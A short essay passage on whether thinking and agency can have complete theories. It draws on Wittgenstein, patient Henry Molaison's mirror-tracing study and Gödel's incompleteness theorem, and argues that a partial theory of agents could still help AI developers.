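Wittgenstein's argument doesn't rule out theories that divide up an everyday concept. Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of his brain in the 1950s. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over several days, although he never remembered having done it before. Psychologists now distinguish memory for events from memory for skills, and have separate theories of each. A Wittgensteinian can rightly say that this distinction doesn't tell us what "remember" means, but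 it does help a doctor predict what such a patient will be able to learn.

A newer doubt doesn't depend on how people use words. One participant in discussions of agent foundations expects the study of thinking to develop as mathematics has, through many new branches and better methods, without ever reaching a final theory. *We are confused about agency* gives a possible reason. Agents invent theories and use them to decide what to do, so a complete account of agents would have to include every theory they might invent. For example, a chess player who learns a new opening plays differently afterwards, and nobody could have predicted those games without knowing the opening.

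That makes a complete theory of agency unlikely, but Ngo doesn't need one. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list settles every question about whole numbers. Mathematicians can still prove that some problems have no general method of solution, which saves other people from looking for one. With a partial theory of agents, a developer might be able to work out which properties of a system will survive further learning, even without being able to predict what the system will learn.
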